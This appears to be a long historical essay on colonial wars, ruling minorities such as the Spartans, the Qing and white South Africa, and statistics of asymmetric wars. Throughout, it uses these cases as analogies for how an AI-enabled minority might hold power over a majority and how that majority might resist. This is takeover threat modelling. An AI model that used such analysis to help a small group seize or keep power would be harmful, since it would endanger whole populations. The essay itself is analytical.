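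An old explanation is that the British ran out of ammunition. Horace Smith-Dorrien, an officer who survived, recalled rusty screws on the ammunition boxes, too few screwdrivers, and quartermasters who would not supply other units. The historians Ian Knight and Mike Snook, using evidence from the battlefield, accept that the men on the right probably ran short but think that most of the line did not. Knight concludes that the line was too long for the number of men in it.

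A second fight on the same day supports Knight's view. Between 3,000 and 4,000 Zulu went on to attack the mission station at Rorke's Drift, where about 150 soldiers had built barricades. The attackers lost at least 351 dead and the defenders 17. The defenders had the same rifles in both fights, and the result depended on whether they had a short, protected line that nobody could get around.

### Adwa, 1896

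Italy held Eritrea, on the Red Sea, and claimed a protectorate over Ethiopia. The claim rested on the Italian text of an 1889 treaty, which required Emperor Menelik II to conduct his foreign affairs through Italy. The Amharic text only allowed him to do so. Menelik rejected the Italian reading, and in September 1895 he called up the armies of his provinces.

One breakdown of Menelik's army puts it at about 80,000 men with rifles and another 20,000 with spears and swords. General Oreste Baratieri had fewer than 18,000 men, and he had given them an older type of rifle to save money by using up old cartridges. The Italians therefore had no great advantage in weapons, and the Ethiopians outnumbered them by about five to one.

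Baratieri knew that the Ethiopians were living off the land and that their army would disperse once the local peasants ran out of food. In 1888 another Italian general had stayed behind his fortifications until an Ethiopian army ran out of supplies and withdrew. But Baratieri had less than five days' food, his government wanted a victory, and his generals thought retreat dishonourable. On the night of 29 February he advanced in separate columns, with poor maps, over ground he did not know. The columns lost touch, and the Ethiopians attacked them one at a time, killing or capturing more than half of the Italian force.

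Modern rifles alone would not have been enough for Menelik to win at Adwa. In January 1895, at Coatit, about 3,900 soldiers, nearly all of them Eritreans under Italian officers, had beaten an army from the Ethiopian province of Tigray that had 12,000 riflemen and 7,000 other fighters. The Italian side lost 95 dead and the Tigrayans about 1,500. At Adwa, Menelik had several armies the size of the Tigrayan one, and the Italian commander had divided his forces.

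### One victory and two different wars

The Zulu captured about 1,000 rifles and 400,000 cartridges at Isandlwana, or roughly 400 shots per rifle, but they could not make more cartridges and had little training with the rifles. Their army was a militia that could stay in the field for only a few weeks before the men had to go home, and it could not quickly replace its dead.

Britain could replace its dead, and the humiliating defeat made the British government feel obliged to win a war it had not wanted. King Cetshwayo had hoped for a negotiated peace. At Kambula on 29 March, about 2,300 soldiers in a fortified camp beat 20,000 Zulu and lost 29 dead. On 4 July Chelmsford reached the Zulu capital, Ulundi, with about 5,200 men, two Gatling guns and ten field guns. He destroyed Zulu military power there, losing no more than 18 dead. The war had lasted less than six months.

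The Zulu had the larger force at Isandlwana, but Britain had more than 30 million people and the Zulu kingdom perhaps 300,000. The small force in a colonial battle usually had a very large society behind it, which limits what we can learn from colonial wars about an AI-enabled minority. A small group with no such society and no working factories might not recover from a defeat on the scale of Isandlwana.

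Italy also had about 30 million people and could have raised another army after Adwa. Instead, the defeat brought down Francesco Crispi's government, and in October 1896 Italy recognised Ethiopia's independence. A second Italian campaign would have faced tens of thousands of riflemen who had just won, whereas Chelmsford's second invasion faced men with spears. Menelik also left Eritrea in Italian hands, so Italy could make peace without giving up its colony. A stronger side's decision to return therefore depends on how difficult another attempt would be, as well as on its resources.

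Ethiopia stayed independent for four decades, but the gap in weapons had reopened by the time Italy invaded again in 1935. At Amba Aradam in February 1936, 70,000 Italian troops with 280 field guns, 5,000 machine guns and 170 aircraft fought 80,000 Ethiopians with 18 field guns and 400 machine guns. Italy suffered about 800 casualties, while 6,000 Ethiopians died. Imported rifles had closed the gap of the 1890s, but Ethiopia lacked the industry to keep up with later weapons.

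### Headrick on steamships, quinine and telegraphs

The historian Daniel Headrick argued in *The Tools of Empire* (1981) that Europe's advantage came from several technologies, including guns, that worked together and made conquest cheap. Steamboats carried cannon up rivers that sailing ships could not easily use, and in the First Opium War they took British forces far up the Yangtze.

Quinine, a drug made from the bark of a South American tree, let Europeans survive malaria. In 1841 fever killed about a third of the Europeans on a British expedition up the Niger. In 1854 William Baikie took a steamer up the same river and gave its crew quinine every day, and all the Europeans came back alive. The telegraph made it possible to control distant territories. In the 1830s a letter from Britain to India and its reply could take two years, but by the 1870s a telegram could be answered the same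 day.

The Sudan campaign fits Headrick's account well. Kitchener's engineers built a railway across the desert, which carried food, ammunition and gunboats in sections. Without it, his machine guns might never have reached Omdurman with enough ammunition. In the Zulu war, by contrast, the telegraph did not yet reach southern Africa, and London learned of Isandlwana nearly three weeks after the battle. Steamships then brought reinforcements within a few months. The British transport and communications system was incomplete, but it was still far better than anything the Zulu had.

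A people trying to catch up with an industrial army needed cartridges, repairs and transport as well as captured or imported weapons. Industrial armies depended on the same support, which gave their opponents something to attack, since a long railway is harder to guard than a camp. The Mahdists, however, did not stop Kitchener's supplies.

### The arms trade and attempts to stop it

Firearms had been in Ethiopia for centuries before they mattered much. *Firearms and Princely Power in Ethiopia in the Nineteenth Century* (Caulk, 1972) explains that cavalry dominated warfare there until the second half of the nineteenth century, and that guns played no part in Tewodros's rise to emperor in 1855. Change then came quickly. *Remington "Rolling Blocks" in the Horn of Africa* (Dunn, 1994) reports that Egypt, Ethiopia and Sudan imported more than 250,000 of these American breech-loading rifles between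 1869 and 1900.

Ethiopia could get modern weapons because the European powers were rivals. Forgotten Weapons' *The Gras in Ethiopia* says that France supplied rifles to hinder Italian expansion, and Russia to support a fellow Orthodox country. Italy itself had promised Menelik military supplies in the treaty that it later used to claim a protectorate. Weapons and Warfare reports that he bought many rifles from the Italians until relations broke down, and gives an estimate of up to 100,000 breech-loaders in his army by 1896.

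Caulk found that rifles, and even machine guns, spread widely enough among Ethiopia's lords to reinforce the country's old divisions. Italy had tried to exploit those divisions before the war by encouraging the leaders of Tigray to break with Emperor Menelik. The attempt failed, and by June 1894 the most important of them had submitted to him. If they had fought for Italy, they would have used the same imported rifles to help the smaller side, as Tlaxcala's warriors helped Cortés.

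Weapons also spread along the East African coast, but with less effect. Pawełczak (2025), in *Firearms in the East African Hinterland and Their Impact*, estimates that gun imports to Zanzibar rose about fivefold between the late 1850s and the late 1880s. In 1888 they reached 80,000 to 100,000. Many of the guns were worn out or badly made, and some reportedly fell apart after the fourth or fifth shot. Damp spoiled the gunpowder, and one ruler and many others died when some exploded as people tried to dry it.

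Historians disagree about how much these guns changed warfare. Richard Reid has argued that in much of eastern Africa they brought prestige more than military power. Pawełczak, who studied a region nearer the coast, thinks they changed how people fought, especially through better fortifications. By the uprising of 1888–90 against German rule, one rebel leader's men were defending a fortress mainly with breech-loaders.

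Pawełczak's evidence also suggests that restrictions could work. The Sultanate of Zanzibar limited the sale of gunpowder, which contributed indirectly to some inland peoples' decision to improve their fighting with spears instead of adopting guns. Buyers needed a gun only once but powder for every shot, so restricting powder was more effective than restricting guns. Zanzibar's control was never complete, because traders brought weapons in from Portuguese territory and, until the early 1880s, from southern Arabia.

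In the Brussels Act of 1890, European governments banned the import of modern rifles and their ammunition into most of Africa between 20 degrees north and 22 degrees south. The Act's main purpose was to end the African slave trade. Governments could make exceptions for their own forces and license the sale of flintlock muskets and ordinary powder. They were therefore trying to keep African armies about half a century behind European ones. Ethiopia lay inside the zone, but rifles kept reaching it through the French port of Djibouti. The ban was more likely to work where a colonial power held the whole coast and did not want to arm its neighbours' enemies.

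Disarming people who already had guns was even harder. The Sotho had bought guns with wages from the diamond mines, and in 1880 the Cape Colony ordered them to hand the weapons in. They refused, fought the colony's troops to a stalemate, and kept their guns in return for a licence fee.

Some states tried to make their own modern weapons. Pawełczak notes that Samori Touré, who ruled a large state in West Africa, had smiths who copied modern rifles. They worked by hand and could not match the output of French arsenals, and France captured him in 1898.

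### The range of colonial wars

Famous battles are a poor guide to how colonial wars usually went. A broader list appears in the appendix to Paul MacDonald's *Civilized Barbarism* (2023), an article in *International Organization* on why colonial powers harmed civilians. It covers 186 colonial wars between 1815 and 2003, each with at least 1,000 deaths on both sides combined.

MacDonald compiled the list to record what states did to civilians rather than to count victories, so it cannot be used to calculate a win rate for either side. The threshold also excludes conquests in which the larger population gave up without much fighting, which may have been the easiest successes for small forces.

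The list still shows how often the same opponents fought again. It includes five wars between Britain and the Ashanti, in what is now Ghana, from 1824 to 1900. It also includes two between Britain and the Mahdists, one that ended in 1885, after the Mahdists had taken Khartoum, and the later war of Omdurman. The Boers, settlers of mainly Dutch descent in southern Africa, defeated Britain in 1881 and lost a much larger war to it in 1902. In these cases the colonial power used time to come back, whereas the premise that the majority has unlimited time assumes that time favours the side trying to end foreign rule.

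Other peoples avoided open battle. MacDonald notes that some withdrew to fortifications or rough ground to cancel the colonial advantage in firepower. Colonial powers often responded by attacking the population instead of the fighters, partly because civilians were easier to find. About three quarters of the states in the colonial wars he studied targeted civilians, compared with less than a third of states in wars between recognised states. The colonial states were more likely to do so when their opponents used guerrilla methods. MacDonald cites Bouda Etemad's estimate that wars of colonial expansion killed 25 to 30 million people, 95 per cent of them civilians.

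The Zulu rebellion of 1906, which MacDonald describes in detail, followed this pattern. Rebels in the colony of Natal refused to pay a new tax, and many hid in the Nkandla forest, where they could ambush the militia. If they had fought in the open, as their grandfathers had, they would have faced machine guns. The militia's commander decided that he could not starve the rebels while they collected food at night, so his men burned homes, destroyed crops and took cattle. In one district alone they burned more than 7,000 huts and left 30,000 people homeless. The historian Shula Marks counts 24 white and between 3,000 and 4,000 African dead.

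## How long ruling minorities lasted and how they fell

After Omdurman, a small number of British officials had to govern millions of people in Sudan. Six other cases, the earliest from antiquity, show how long a small group could rule a large majority. The Spartans ruled the helots, an unfree farming population in southern Greece. The Manchus governed China as the Qing dynasty. French planters ran Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, and the British ruled India. White minorities governed Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe, and South Africa. All six groups lost power, but some held it for centuries, and the majority's own efforts were often only part of the reason they fell.

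### How small the minorities were

No ancient count of the helots survives. In *Helot Numbers*, Scheidel calculated how many people the Spartans' farmland could have fed in the early fifth century BC. He estimates that there were between 69,000 and 219,000 helots alongside about 30,000 Spartans, including families, which would make the Spartans 12 to 30 per cent of the two groups combined. Herodotus's figure of seven helots for each Spartan soldier at the battle of Plataea fits his calculation only if harvests were large and everyone ate little.

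In practice, "Manchu" in China meant anyone in the Eight Banners, a hereditary military organisation that also included Mongol and Han Chinese families. Rhoads, in *Manchus and Han*, estimates that there were about six million banner people in the late nineteenth century, just over 1 per cent of the population. About 300,000 of them were soldiers. Moll-Murata (2016) puts the banner elite at about 2 per cent.

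Estimates put whites at about 6 to 7 per cent of Saint-Domingue's population in 1789. Popkin's *The Haitian Revolution (1791-1804)* (2014) gives 30,000 whites, 28,000 free people of colour and 480,000 enslaved people, so whites were just under 6 per cent. Geggus's *The British Occupation of Saint Domingue 1793-98* (1978) gives 7 per cent, and TheCollector's *The Haitian Revolution* counts about 40,000 whites, which is also 7 per cent.

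The figures for the other three come from censuses. India's 1901 census found about 170,000 Europeans among 294 million people, or one in 1,700. Whites were 4.5 per cent of Rhodesia's population in 1969. In South Africa they were 21 per cent in 1911 and 11 per cent in 1996, two years after white rule ended.

| Minority | Share of population | Years of rule | Main means of control | How it ended |
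|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spartans over the helots | 12–30% | About 250–350 in Messenia, to 369 BC | Full-time citizen army, terror, freedom for some helots who fought | Thebes invaded and freed the Messenian helots |
| Manchus in China | 1–2% | 268, from 1644 to 1912 | Garrisons, Han officials and Han troops | Han troops and officials changed sides |
| Planters of Saint-Domingue | 6–7% | About 130, to the 1790s | Slavery, a militia of free people of colour, French troops | The enslaved majority won a war |
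| British in India | Below 0.1% | 190, from 1757 to 1947 | Indian soldiers, officials and princes | Britain withdrew |
| Whites in Rhodesia | About 5% | 90, from 1890 to 1980 | Control of land, votes and the army | Guerrilla war, sanctions and a negotiated election |
| Whites in South Africa | 21%, falling to 11% | 84, from 1910 to 1994 | Pass laws, police, control of land and votes | Negotiated election |

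The starting dates are partly a matter of choice. Historians disagree about when Sparta conquered Messenia, the region west of its homeland. Britain controlled Bengal from 1757 but most of the subcontinent only from about 1818. Dutch settlers had been at the Cape since 1652.

### How they ruled

All of these minorities relied on people from the majority to help them govern. By 1947 more than half of the roughly 1,000 officers of the Indian Civil Service, the senior British administration, were Indian, as were nearly all the clerks and policemen under them. Indian princes governed about two fifths of India's territory under British supervision. By the late 1970s black soldiers and policemen made up more than half of Rhodesia's security forces, and about half of South Africa's police were black in the last years of white rule.

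The Manchus had depended on others from the beginning. *A Demographic estimate of the population of the Qing eight banners* (2016) notes that they conquered China with Mongol and Han allies inside the banners. They then governed through Han officials, most of whom qualified by examination. Between 1851 and 1864, the Taiping rebels took much of southern China and massacred the banner garrison at Nanjing. The dynasty relied mainly on new Han armies to defeat them.

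Collaborators are easier to find in a divided population. In Saint-Domingue the free people of colour had grievances against the whites, but they also had much to lose from a slave revolt. They owned about a third of the slaves and made up most of the militia that policed them. Rulers sometimes deepened such divisions on purpose. South Africa's government assigned black citizens to ten "homelands" by language, so that the country officially had several minorities and no majority.

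Most of the six also tried to keep weapons out of the majority's hands. According to tradition, Spartans at home took the straps off their shields so that helots could not use them. From 1878 most Indians needed a licence to own a gun. These controls work only if the rulers stay well armed, and the Manchus did not. In the 1890s a commander bought 3,000 modern rifles for the banner garrison at Xi'an, but by 1911 they had been sold.

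Ruling minorities used terror to make organising dangerous. History Skills' *The horrifying reality of being a helot slave in ancient Sparta* describes the Krypteia as a kind of secret police that killed potential helot leaders, although some historians think it was mainly a rite of passage for young Spartans. Thucydides reports that the Spartans once invited the helots who had fought best to come forward to be freed, then killed about 2,000 of them. South Africa's government used informers, detention without trial, and pass books that let the police check whether a black person was allowed to be in a place.

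A minority that uses terror can also lose its allies. In October 1790 Vincent Ogé, a free man of colour, led a small uprising in Saint-Domingue to demand equal rights for his group. The colonists executed him so cruelly that, according to Popkin, the National Assembly in France blamed them and granted rights to some free people of colour. A split then opened between the planters and the government whose troops they needed.

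A ruling minority can also merge with the people it rules, leaving no separate group to overthrow. A few thousand Normans took over England after 1066. No uprising drove them out, and their descendants became English. The Qing emperors, by contrast, adopted Chinese learning and methods of government but kept their own people separate from the Chinese. Rhoads shows that banner people in the late nineteenth century still mostly lived in walled quarters, answered to their own officials, could not go into trade and needed permission to travel. An 1865 edict allowed them to leave the banner system, but it had almost no effect.

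This separation helped revolutionaries identify and kill Manchus in 1911. In Wuchang, revolutionary soldiers stopped people in the street, made them say the number 666, and killed those with a Manchu accent. The identification problem usually protects the majority, but here the minority could not hide.

### The Indian rebellion of 1857

In 1857 the East India Company, a trading company under British government supervision, still ruled British India. Its three armies, based in Bengal, Madras and Bombay, had roughly 230,000 Indian soldiers and 40,000 to 45,000 Europeans. Indian soldiers in the Bengal army, the largest of the three, had grievances over pay, terms of service and the Company's annexation of Awadh, where many of their families lived. They also heard that the cartridges for a new rifle, which they would have to bite open, were greased with cow and pig fat. Cow fat would defile Hindus,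 and pig fat would defile Muslims.

On 10 May soldiers at Meerut mutinied, killed some of their officers and marched to Delhi. There they proclaimed the last Mughal emperor, a man in his eighties, their leader. By the usual count, 54 of the Bengal army's 74 regular infantry regiments mutinied in whole or in part, and only 12 survived into the army that replaced it. Peasants, landlords and dispossessed princes joined in across much of the north.

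The Company depended on Indian soldiers to rule Indians, a weakness La Boétie would have recognised, and in the north it lost those soldiers within weeks. Few uprisings have so directly attacked what a ruling minority depended on. The rebellion still failed, partly because the regiments did not rise together. Telegraph operators in Delhi sent a warning before the rebels reached them, and on 13 May the British at Lahore disarmed their Bengal regiments before the soldiers had heard the news.

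The Company could also call on other Indians. Nearly all of the Madras and Bombay armies stayed loyal, as did most of the great princes. In the Punjab the British recruited thousands of Sikhs and Muslims. The Bengal army had helped to conquer the Sikh kingdom less than ten years earlier, and many Sikhs had no wish to restore a Mughal emperor. When the British stormed Delhi on 14 September, fewer than half of the soldiers on their side were British, and no regiment sent from Britain in response to the mutiny had yet arrived.

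Reinforcements mattered more in the next stage. Britain first diverted troops from a war in Persia and an expedition to China, then sent many more from home. By 1859 it had more than doubled its European force in India. Nepal's ruler brought an army to help retake Lucknow in March 1858, and most organised fighting ended that year. Estimates of Indian deaths run from about 100,000 to 800,000, and the higher figure includes deaths from famine and disease.

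The rebellion led Parliament to transfer India from the Company to the Crown in 1858. To fix the weakness that the rebels had exploited, the new government raised the ratio of British to Indian soldiers from about one in six to about one in three, put nearly all the artillery in British hands, and mixed men from different regions and religions so that one regiment could be used against another. British rule lasted another ninety years.

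A ruling minority can survive the loss of much of its army if the rest stays loyal. British rule in India might have ended if Indian soldiers in all of the Company's armies had rebelled, but it survived the revolt in the Bengal army.

### Haiti, 1791–1804

The enslaved people of Saint-Domingue are the clearest case of a majority that overthrew its rulers by force. Yet Geggus points out that there had been comparatively little slave resistance in the colony before. If victory came from repeated attempts, we would expect it somewhere with a longer history of revolt.

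On the night of 22 August 1791, enslaved workers on the northern plain of Saint-Domingue rose in a coordinated revolt, killed masters and burned plantations. The whites kept the main towns, and by the autumn of 1792 French troops had regained most of the colony. Then the revolution in France split the rulers. Most whites refused to obey the commissioners sent by the radicals in France. When white opponents tried to seize the main port in June 1793, the commissioners, short of men, offered freedom to rebels who would fight for them. By October they had abolished slavery throughout the colony.

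Popkin thinks that superior military technology let the whites keep control, even though they were outnumbered more than ten to one, until they fell out among themselves and turned the free people of colour against them. Other slave societies in the New World mostly avoided these divisions. Madison Smartt Bell, whose biography of the Haitian leader Toussaint Louverture appears in The New York Review of Books, agrees with historians who believe the planters could have put down the revolt by granting the free people of colour full citizenship at the start.

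The gap in weapons closed because the great powers were at war. Spain armed and employed rebel leaders against France. France then armed former slaves against Spain and Britain, and American merchants later sold weapons to Toussaint. Britain, which some planters had invited, held part of the colony until 1798. Geggus, in *The British Army and the Slave Revolt*, estimates that Britain sent more than 20,000 soldiers there. Disease killed more than half of them. By the time the British left, the former slaves had an experienced army with muskets and cannon.

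Toussaint had built the best part of that army. He had been a slave but was free before the revolution, and at one time owned a few slaves himself. He fought for Spain, changed sides to France in May 1794, negotiated the British withdrawal, and played the foreign powers off against one another while he removed his rivals. By 1801 he governed the colony almost as an independent state.

Napoleon made peace with Britain that year, which opened the sea to French ships, and he sent an army under his brother-in-law, Charles Leclerc. It landed early in 1802, took the ports and persuaded most of Toussaint's generals to change sides. Toussaint gave up in May. The French arrested him in June and shipped him to France, where he died in prison. Capturing the leader and winning over the command had been enough to paralyse the Inca state.

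But many former slaves kept fighting without their generals, and more joined when they learned that France had restored slavery in Guadeloupe. Meanwhile yellow fever was destroying the French army. Survivors of the disease are immune, and many people who had grown up in the Caribbean or West Africa had already had it, while soldiers fresh from Europe had not. Leclerc died of it in November. Toussaint's former deputy, Jean-Jacques Dessalines, and other generals rejoined the rebels. War with Britain resumed in May 1803 and cut the French off from supplies. The last commander surrendered at the end of the year, and Dessalines proclaimed Haiti's independence on 1 January 1804.

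Perlego's *Haitian Revolution Causes* includes an estimate that 200,000 black Haitians, 100,000 French and British soldiers and 25,000 white colonists died from all causes.

The French defeat in Saint-Domingue in 1802–03 depended on both the rebels and outside help. Guadeloupe had yellow fever too, but the French crushed resistance there in months, so disease alone was not enough to defeat them. Without the fever and the British navy, though, Napoleon could have kept replacing his losses. The rebels kept an army in the field long enough for several misfortunes to hit the French at once, most of them outside the rebels' control.

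Winning did not give the majority control of the government in Haiti either. Toussaint had made most former slaves return to plantation work, for pay but without the right to leave, and had given his officers large estates. Popkin traces Haiti's later rule by a military caste to this system.

### How the others fell

The helots had their best opportunity around 464 BC, when an earthquake killed many Spartans. Rebels held a mountain in Messenia for years, until Sparta let them leave under a truce. Sparta had 8,000 or 9,000 adult male citizens in the early fifth century, but Aristotle later put the number below 1,000. Few citizens were left to defend Sparta when Thebes beat it at Leuctra in 371 BC. The Theban army then marched into Messenia, freed the helots who had stayed there and helped to found a free city. The helots nearer to Sparta remained unfree for well over another century.

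China comes closest to fitting the pattern of repeated attempts. By the usual count, republican revolutionaries launched ten failed uprisings between 1895 and 1911. The next began after a bomb accidentally exploded in Hankou and exposed their plot. Soldiers in neighbouring Wuchang who feared arrest mutinied on 10 October 1911, and most of the province's modern army joined them.

The Qing still had the stronger forces. According to Rhoads, the court moved up to 25,000 soldiers more than 600 miles by train, in journeys of about forty hours, and retook Hankou on 1 November. But most of those troops were Han, and many of their officers were protégés of Yuan Shikai, a Han general whom the court had dismissed and now had to recall. Yuan could probably have retaken Wuchang as well, but he halted and used his position to bargain with both sides. Meanwhile, according to *The Politics of Rights and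 the 1911 Revolution in China*, the local gentry and officials turned against the monarchy in all fourteen provinces that declared independence, and their defection made its fall inevitable.

At Xi'an, a revolutionary officer discovered a poorly defended stretch of the Manchu quarter's wall on 23 October, and the revolutionaries broke in the next day. A missionary who later investigated estimated that at least 10,000 of the quarter's roughly 20,000 people were killed or took their own lives. The breach doomed the garrison, but the dynasty held on for almost four more months, until Yuan negotiated its abdication. Its fatal weakness was its dependence on Han soldiers and officials, which had been obvious since 1644.

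In India, the British ran short of money and lost confidence in their Indian forces at about the same time. The Second World War left Britain owing India more than £1 billion. In February 1946, between 10,000 and 20,000 sailors of the Royal Indian Navy mutinied. Later that year the viceroy, Lord Wavell, warned London that he could not hold the country beyond the spring of 1948. Decades of mass campaigns had made India harder and more expensive to govern, and the Labour government had little wish to keep governing it. Britain left in August 1947, though it had not been defeated militarily there.

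Rhodesia's army won most of its engagements with the guerrillas, but the war took up more and more of the white population's time. Portugal's departure from Mozambique in 1975 gave the guerrillas a long border to cross. South Africa, Rhodesia's main ally, had been pressing Rhodesia to negotiate since late 1974, and pressed harder in 1976. By 1978 more than 10,000 whites a year were leaving, out of a population that had never reached 300,000. Robert Mugabe, a guerrilla leader, came to power through elections in 1980.

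White South Africa's army was undefeated, and the government had six nuclear weapons, which it dismantled before it gave up power. Nuclear weapons could not make miners go to work or township residents pay rent. A revolt that began in 1984 made many townships ungovernable, and in 1985 foreign banks refused to renew the country's loans. The end of the Cold War removed the government's main claim on Western sympathy. In 1992, 69 per cent of white voters backed negotiations to end their own monopoly on power. They could expect to keep their homes and most of their property, a much better prospect than the Manchus of Xi'an had faced.

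In the six cases, the rulers mostly lost soldiers, money, allies or the will to continue, usually more than one of these. Resistance by the majority caused some of those losses and made others more damaging. Outside powers were important in nearly every case, including Thebes in Messenia, Britain at sea off Haiti and foreign lenders in South Africa. A minority that ruled the whole world would have no foreign enemies or creditors, so its subjects would not get the outside help that most of these majorities received.

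### The need for labour

All of these minorities lived off the majority's work. Cartledge and Spawforth write in *Boundaries* that Sparta's power between about 550 and 370 BC rested on the helots' farming, which left citizens free to train for war. Taxes on Han peasants paid the banner soldiers, and Indian taxpayers paid for the army that held India. White farmers and mine owners in southern Africa employed huge numbers of black workers, who could strike. About 300,000 South African miners struck for three weeks in 1987. They did not win the pay rise they wanted, but the strike showed how much of the economy they could stop.

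This dependence limited how much violence the rulers could use. The Spartans could murder 2,000 helots, but killing all of them would have left no helots to farm the Spartans' land.

Rulers' need for labour gave the people they ruled less protection where new workers were available. Geggus reports that just before the revolution, ships were bringing nearly 40,000 enslaved Africans a year to Saint-Domingue, so planters could replace labourers who died. In October 1802 Leclerc wrote to Napoleon that France would have to kill all the black people in the mountains except children under twelve, and half of those on the plains. He could propose this because he assumed that the slave trade would supply replacements. Machines that could do the work of labourers and soldiers would remove this protection altogether.

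Settlers who wanted land more than labour behaved differently from the rulers in the table. In Australia and much of North America they drove out or killed many of the inhabitants, disease killed many more, and the settlers became the majority. Lists of ruling minorities therefore leave out these colonies, where the original majority lost most completely.

### How long "eventually" took

These six cases are well known and picked by hand, so they can't give a reliable failure rate, especially since minorities that fell within a year or two have left less of a record. The fact that all six ended means little because the list includes only past regimes. Six cases are also too few to show whether a regime becomes less likely to fall in a given year as it ages.

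The six cases give an idea of how long subject majorities waited for minority rule to end. A family in northern China that submitted to the Qing in 1644 would have had about ten generations of descendants under the dynasty. Some of them would not have called this a defeat, because many Han families served the Qing willingly, as La Boétie thought later generations would, and prospered. But a helot born in Messenia in 600 BC had no prospect of liberation in his lifetime or that of his great-grandchildren, since the Messenian helots were not freed until 369 BC. White rule in a united South Africa was the shortest of the six, yet Nelson Mandela was 75 when he first voted, in the election that made him president.

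## Statistics of wars between unequal sides

Political scientists have compiled lists of hundreds of wars between strong and weak opponents, which allow firmer estimates than six ruling minorities can. In these lists, strong states won about four in five of their wars in the nineteenth century and half or fewer in the late twentieth. This decline is only limited evidence that a majority can defeat a small group with better weapons, because one list measures strength partly by population, so many of the weaker sides that won were also the less numerous.

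### Arreguin-Toft's 200 conflicts

*How the Weak Win Wars* (Arreguin-Toft, 2005) covers 200 asymmetric conflicts fought between 1800 and 2003. Arreguin-Toft calculated each side's power by multiplying its population by the size of its armed forces at the start of the war. He included a conflict only if the strong side had at least ten times the power of the weak side. He then halved the strong side's figure, because great powers usually have commitments elsewhere, so the smallest gap he counts is 5 to 1.

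The threshold is lower than it sounds, because a state with 3.2 times as many people and 3.2 times as many soldiers as its opponent already has ten times the power. The figure excludes weapons because Arreguin-Toft treats technology as a multiplier of power rather than part of it.

Strong sides won 71.5 per cent of the conflicts, but their share fell in every period.

| Period | Conflicts | Won by the strong side |
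|---|---|---|
| 1800–49 | 34 | 88.2% |
| 1850–99 | 78 | 79.5% |
| 1900–49 | 43 | 65.1% |
| 1950–99 | 43 | 48.8% |

These periods contain 198 conflicts. The other two are the American-led wars in Afghanistan (2002) and Iraq (2003), and the overall figure of 71.5 per cent is correct only if both count as victories for the strong side. A summary of Arreguin-Toft's book describes Afghanistan as a war that the United States won in a few months. The Taliban, whom the United States had driven from power, retook the capital in August 2021, so at least one of the victories on the list was a battlefield victory that did not bring lasting control.

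### Why the strong side loses

One explanation for why strong sides lose is that they have less at stake. Mack (1975), in *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars*, drew on the wars in Vietnam and Algeria to argue that a great power fighting a small nation abroad is not fighting for survival. Its government also needs money, soldiers and political support for other purposes, so the longer victory takes, the harder the war becomes to justify. The small nation is fighting for its independence, so it can put up with far more.

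If Mack is right, a strong side whose survival is at stake should be much harder to wear down. An AI-enabled minority ruling its own country might expect prison or death if it lost power, so its subjects could not count on it to lose interest.

Arreguin-Toft accepts that a difference in interests can explain why strong sides lose, but says it cannot explain why they lose more often than they used to. Britain's survival was not at stake in most of its nineteenth-century colonial wars either, and it usually won them. He argues that the match between the two sides' strategies matters more than their power. A side using a direct strategy tries to destroy the enemy's armed forces, while a side using an indirect one, such as guerrilla warfare, avoids battle and tries to outlast the enemy. When both sides take the same approach, the strong side usually wins because it has more resources. When the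 strong side fights directly and the weak side indirectly, the war drags on until people in the stronger country want to end it.

On this account, strong states began to lose more often because the two kinds of strategy were used against each other more often. After the Second World War, the United States, the Soviet Union and the European powers prepared to destroy one another's armies. Meanwhile, several Asian movements and states adopted guerrilla warfare because they could not match their opponents' technology.

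Lyall and Wilson (2009), in *Rage against the Machines*, point out that strategies change during a war and are hard to reduce to a single type. They also note that Arreguin-Toft's first test did not control for terrain, type of government or the size of the power gap, so the effect he attributes to strategy could come from something else about the two sides. Like Mack, he assumes that the strong side can stop fighting without unacceptable harm to itself. If it cannot, a long war need not favour the weak.

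### How machines can make an army ignorant

Lyall and Wilson studied the 286 insurgencies between 1800 and 2005 in which the rebels used guerrilla methods, at least 1,000 people died in battle, and each side suffered at least 100 casualties. Great powers defeated the insurgents in nearly 81 per cent of these wars before the First World War and in 40 per cent after it. Other states defeated them in 80 per cent before the war and 33 per cent after it.

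They argue that the change happened because armies replaced soldiers with machines. Before the First World War, an army took most of its supplies from the country where it was fighting. Soldiers bought, requisitioned or stole food from local people, and these encounters, however brutal, taught them the local languages and quarrels. An army could often learn which families to punish for helping the rebels and which to reward because they might help the army instead.

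From 1917, armies relied more and more on tanks, trucks and aircraft. These need crews and mechanics, which leaves fewer soldiers to patrol on foot. They also need fuel and spare parts that a village cannot provide, so the army brings its supplies from home and has little reason to deal with the people around it. Its soldiers live on large bases and travel in armoured vehicles.

Such an army learns little about the population, so it has even more trouble telling rebels from civilians. It can let the rebels operate freely, or arrest and attack people without knowing whether they are rebels. If the innocent are as likely to suffer as the guilty, staying out of the rebellion no longer keeps anyone safe, and joining may bring some protection. The army's operations then produce recruits for the insurgency.

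The figures fit this account fairly well. Among wars after 1917, moving from the least mechanised quarter of armies to the most mechanised cut the estimated chance of victory by about half, although the true reduction could be anywhere from 7 to 89 per cent. The relationship held when Lyall and Wilson compared wars within the same decade. Even in the earlier period, armies that supplemented foraging with railways did somewhat worse than those that only foraged.

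After 1945, states that used more than 25 helicopters won 4 of 32 wars, while the rest won 41 of 103. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a government may send helicopters to a war that is already going badly. The main measure avoids this problem because it counts a state's armoured vehicles in the year before the war began.

Lyall and Wilson recommend more infantry, better language training, and smaller bases closer to the population. A large state could do all of this if it accepted the casualties, but an AI-enabled minority would have hardly any infantry to send. It would have to use machines to collect information about the population or rely on collaborators.

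### Two American divisions in Iraq

Lyall and Wilson tested whether mechanisation keeps soldiers ignorant by comparing two American divisions that occupied neighbouring parts of northern Iraq in 2003–04. The 4th Infantry Division was the most heavily mechanised unit in the US Army, and the 101st Air Assault Division was one of the least.

| | 101st | 4th |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers | 20,000 | 17,000 |
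| Soldiers per vehicle | 68 | 10 |
| People in its area | 6.4 million | 3.4 million |
| Arrests per day | 11 | 33 |
| Soldiers killed | 84 | 34 |

The 101st sent out 200 to 250 patrols a day, most of them on foot and many with Iraqi forces. The task force that included the 4th had 35,000 soldiers but averaged only 169 patrols a day, mostly in vehicles. One soldier in the 101st said that nobody can make eye contact from a vehicle going 20 or 30 miles an hour.

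The 101st received no tips from local people in May 2003, about 150 a week by September and 370 a week by the following January. These tips let it raid particular houses. The 4th made three times as many arrests, but the army's inspector general found that it was detaining whole villages because its soldiers could not tell who mattered. The 101st faced about five attacks a day, while American divisions in Iraq averaged about 25 and the 4th faced the most.

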